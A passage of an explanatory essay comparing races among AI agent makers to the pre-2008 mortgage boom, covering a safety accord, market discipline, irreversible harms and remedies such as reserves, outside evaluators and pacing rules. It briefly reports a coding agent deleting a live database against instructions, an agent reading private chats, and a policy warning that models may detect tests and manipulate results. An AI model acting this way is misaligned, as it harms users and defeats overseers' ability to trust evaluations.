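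Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "morally binding", and Congress may later turn parts of the accord into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

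How much the audits achieve will depend partly on who hires the auditors. If the companies do, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest that the rating agencies had before 2007.

Like the 2013 guidance on leveraged lending, the accord could have little effect if its terms are vague, and business could move to companies it does not cover. Only six companies signed it, and smaller companies, including the startups behind Instinct and Town, also sell agents that act for their users.

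### The case that careless companies lose

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that races to cut corners on safety are neither new nor inevitable. They point to driverless cars, where careful companies have done better than careless ones. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold its driverless division two years later. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, became the leading American robotaxi company.

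This is self-limiting defection, and much about agents suggests it could happen again. In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database although he had told it to change nothing. Mortgage investors in 2005 had no comparable, immediate sign that something had gone wrong, but this customer noticed at once and described the deletion online. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced new safeguards within days.

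The companies that agents deal with can also limit what agents do. Some banks and retailers have blocked them, Paul reports. In November, after a columnist accused Muse of reading private chats on his computer, Apple changed its operating system to give people more control over the data that agents use. Warehouse banks had similar power over subprime lenders, but they used it only when the loans were already going bad.

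Still, the driverless-car example depends on conditions that only partly apply to agents. A crash happens in public, the police can identify the car, and in California the company needs a permit that the state can withdraw. A consumer agent needs no such permit, and nobody may notice that it has read a private message. Waymo also had Alphabet, Google's parent company, to pay for years of slow progress, just as Wells Fargo's other businesses supported it through the boom. A careful startup without a rich owner might not have survived long enough to be proved right.

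Customers don't always punish mistakes. Muse was still topping the download charts in mid-November, after two months of reported incidents. It might have grown faster without them, and users who haven't been harmed may reasonably think the convenience is worth the risk. But its record so far is little evidence that bad publicity alone will restrain an agent's maker. Pressure from Apple and the banks, which control things that agents need, worked fastest.

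### Where agents could be worse than bad loans

The government could rescue Citigroup's creditors because lost money can be replaced. Some harm from AI can't be undone. If an agent exposes a private message, nobody can make it secret again. At the extreme, Anthropic's policy addresses models that help people make biological weapons, or that commit sabotage leading "irreversibly" to higher odds of a later global catastrophe. Today's shopping agents are not known to pose such dangers, but the companies that sell them are competing to build more capable models.

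In the two-bank example, a crash destroys the aggressive bank, and the cautious one survives. A large enough AI disaster would hurt the cautious company as well as the aggressive one, along with everyone else. Caution then brings no later reward, because there may be no failed rival to buy and no market to win back. This removes one of the few financial reasons for patience in the lending case.

Risk is also harder to measure for AI agents than it was for mortgages. Lenders had decades of default records, though many drew the wrong lesson from them, while a new AI model may behave differently from the previous one. Mortgage applications could contain lies, but the loans themselves did not behave differently under audit, whereas Anthropic's policy warns that models may increasingly be able to detect tests and manipulate the results. The policy adds that AI might one day do much of the research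 behind the assessment of its own safety.

An AI boom could feed itself more directly than the lending boom did through house prices. Developers already use their models to help build better ones, so a company that deploys a new model internally early may get the next one sooner. A lead gained through haste could therefore grow, whereas the fastest-growing banks lost their advantage within about two years. Amodei, who doesn't make the comparison with housing, thinks it would be dangerous to let models build their successors with no human involvement or understanding.

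### Which remedies carry over

Agent makers could be required to hold reserves or buy insurance, just as banks must hold capital against losses. In the example with a 2% chance of $10 billion in damage, a company that had to cover the full amount would expect the aggressive release to lose $100 million a year, and would drop it. The amount to require is hard to set. Bank regulators could start from a loan's face value, but the harm an agent might do has no obvious limit, and the insurers who might have priced it are asking to exclude it from their policies. Reserves suit damage that money can repair, such as mistaken purchases, but paying them out after a catastrophe would not undo the harm.

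Deferred pay applies less well to AI agents. If everyday errors appear within weeks, delaying bonuses by a year or two would be an easy way to hold managers accountable for them. Rare disasters would require a much longer delay, and even that would not restrain a manager who sincerely thinks the agent is safe. In a disaster on the scale that Anthropic's policy describes, losing a bonus would also matter little to the manager.

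Better disclosure looks more promising. In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law requiring AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly an employee's access. This is close to what Foster and Young thought investors needed from fund managers. Lifland supports the idea, although he disagrees with Amodei on much else. The evaluators would have to be independent of the companies they evaluate in a way the rating agencies were not.

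Private rules can also work if a company that controls something essential enforces them, as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did with their credit-score cutoffs. Apple and Google are in a similar position, because agents on phones and computers depend on the permissions their operating systems grant. But both also have their own AI products to promote.

Rules that bind every company address the race itself, because no company loses ground to its rivals by obeying them. Amodei proposes that every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He would go much further and pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

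The design of a common rule matters as much as its existence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested shared limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but think companies could game it. For example, a developer might build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and its score would understate its abilities. Pachocki acknowledges that the limit would miss advances made after pre-training. State lending laws had the same flaw in 2004, when lenders competed by taking risks that the laws did not cover.

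A rule also has to cover all the important rivals. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a domestic limit could not slow American companies for long before others caught up. No American regulator could solve this problem alone, whereas nearly all the mortgage lenders of 2005 answered to some American authority.
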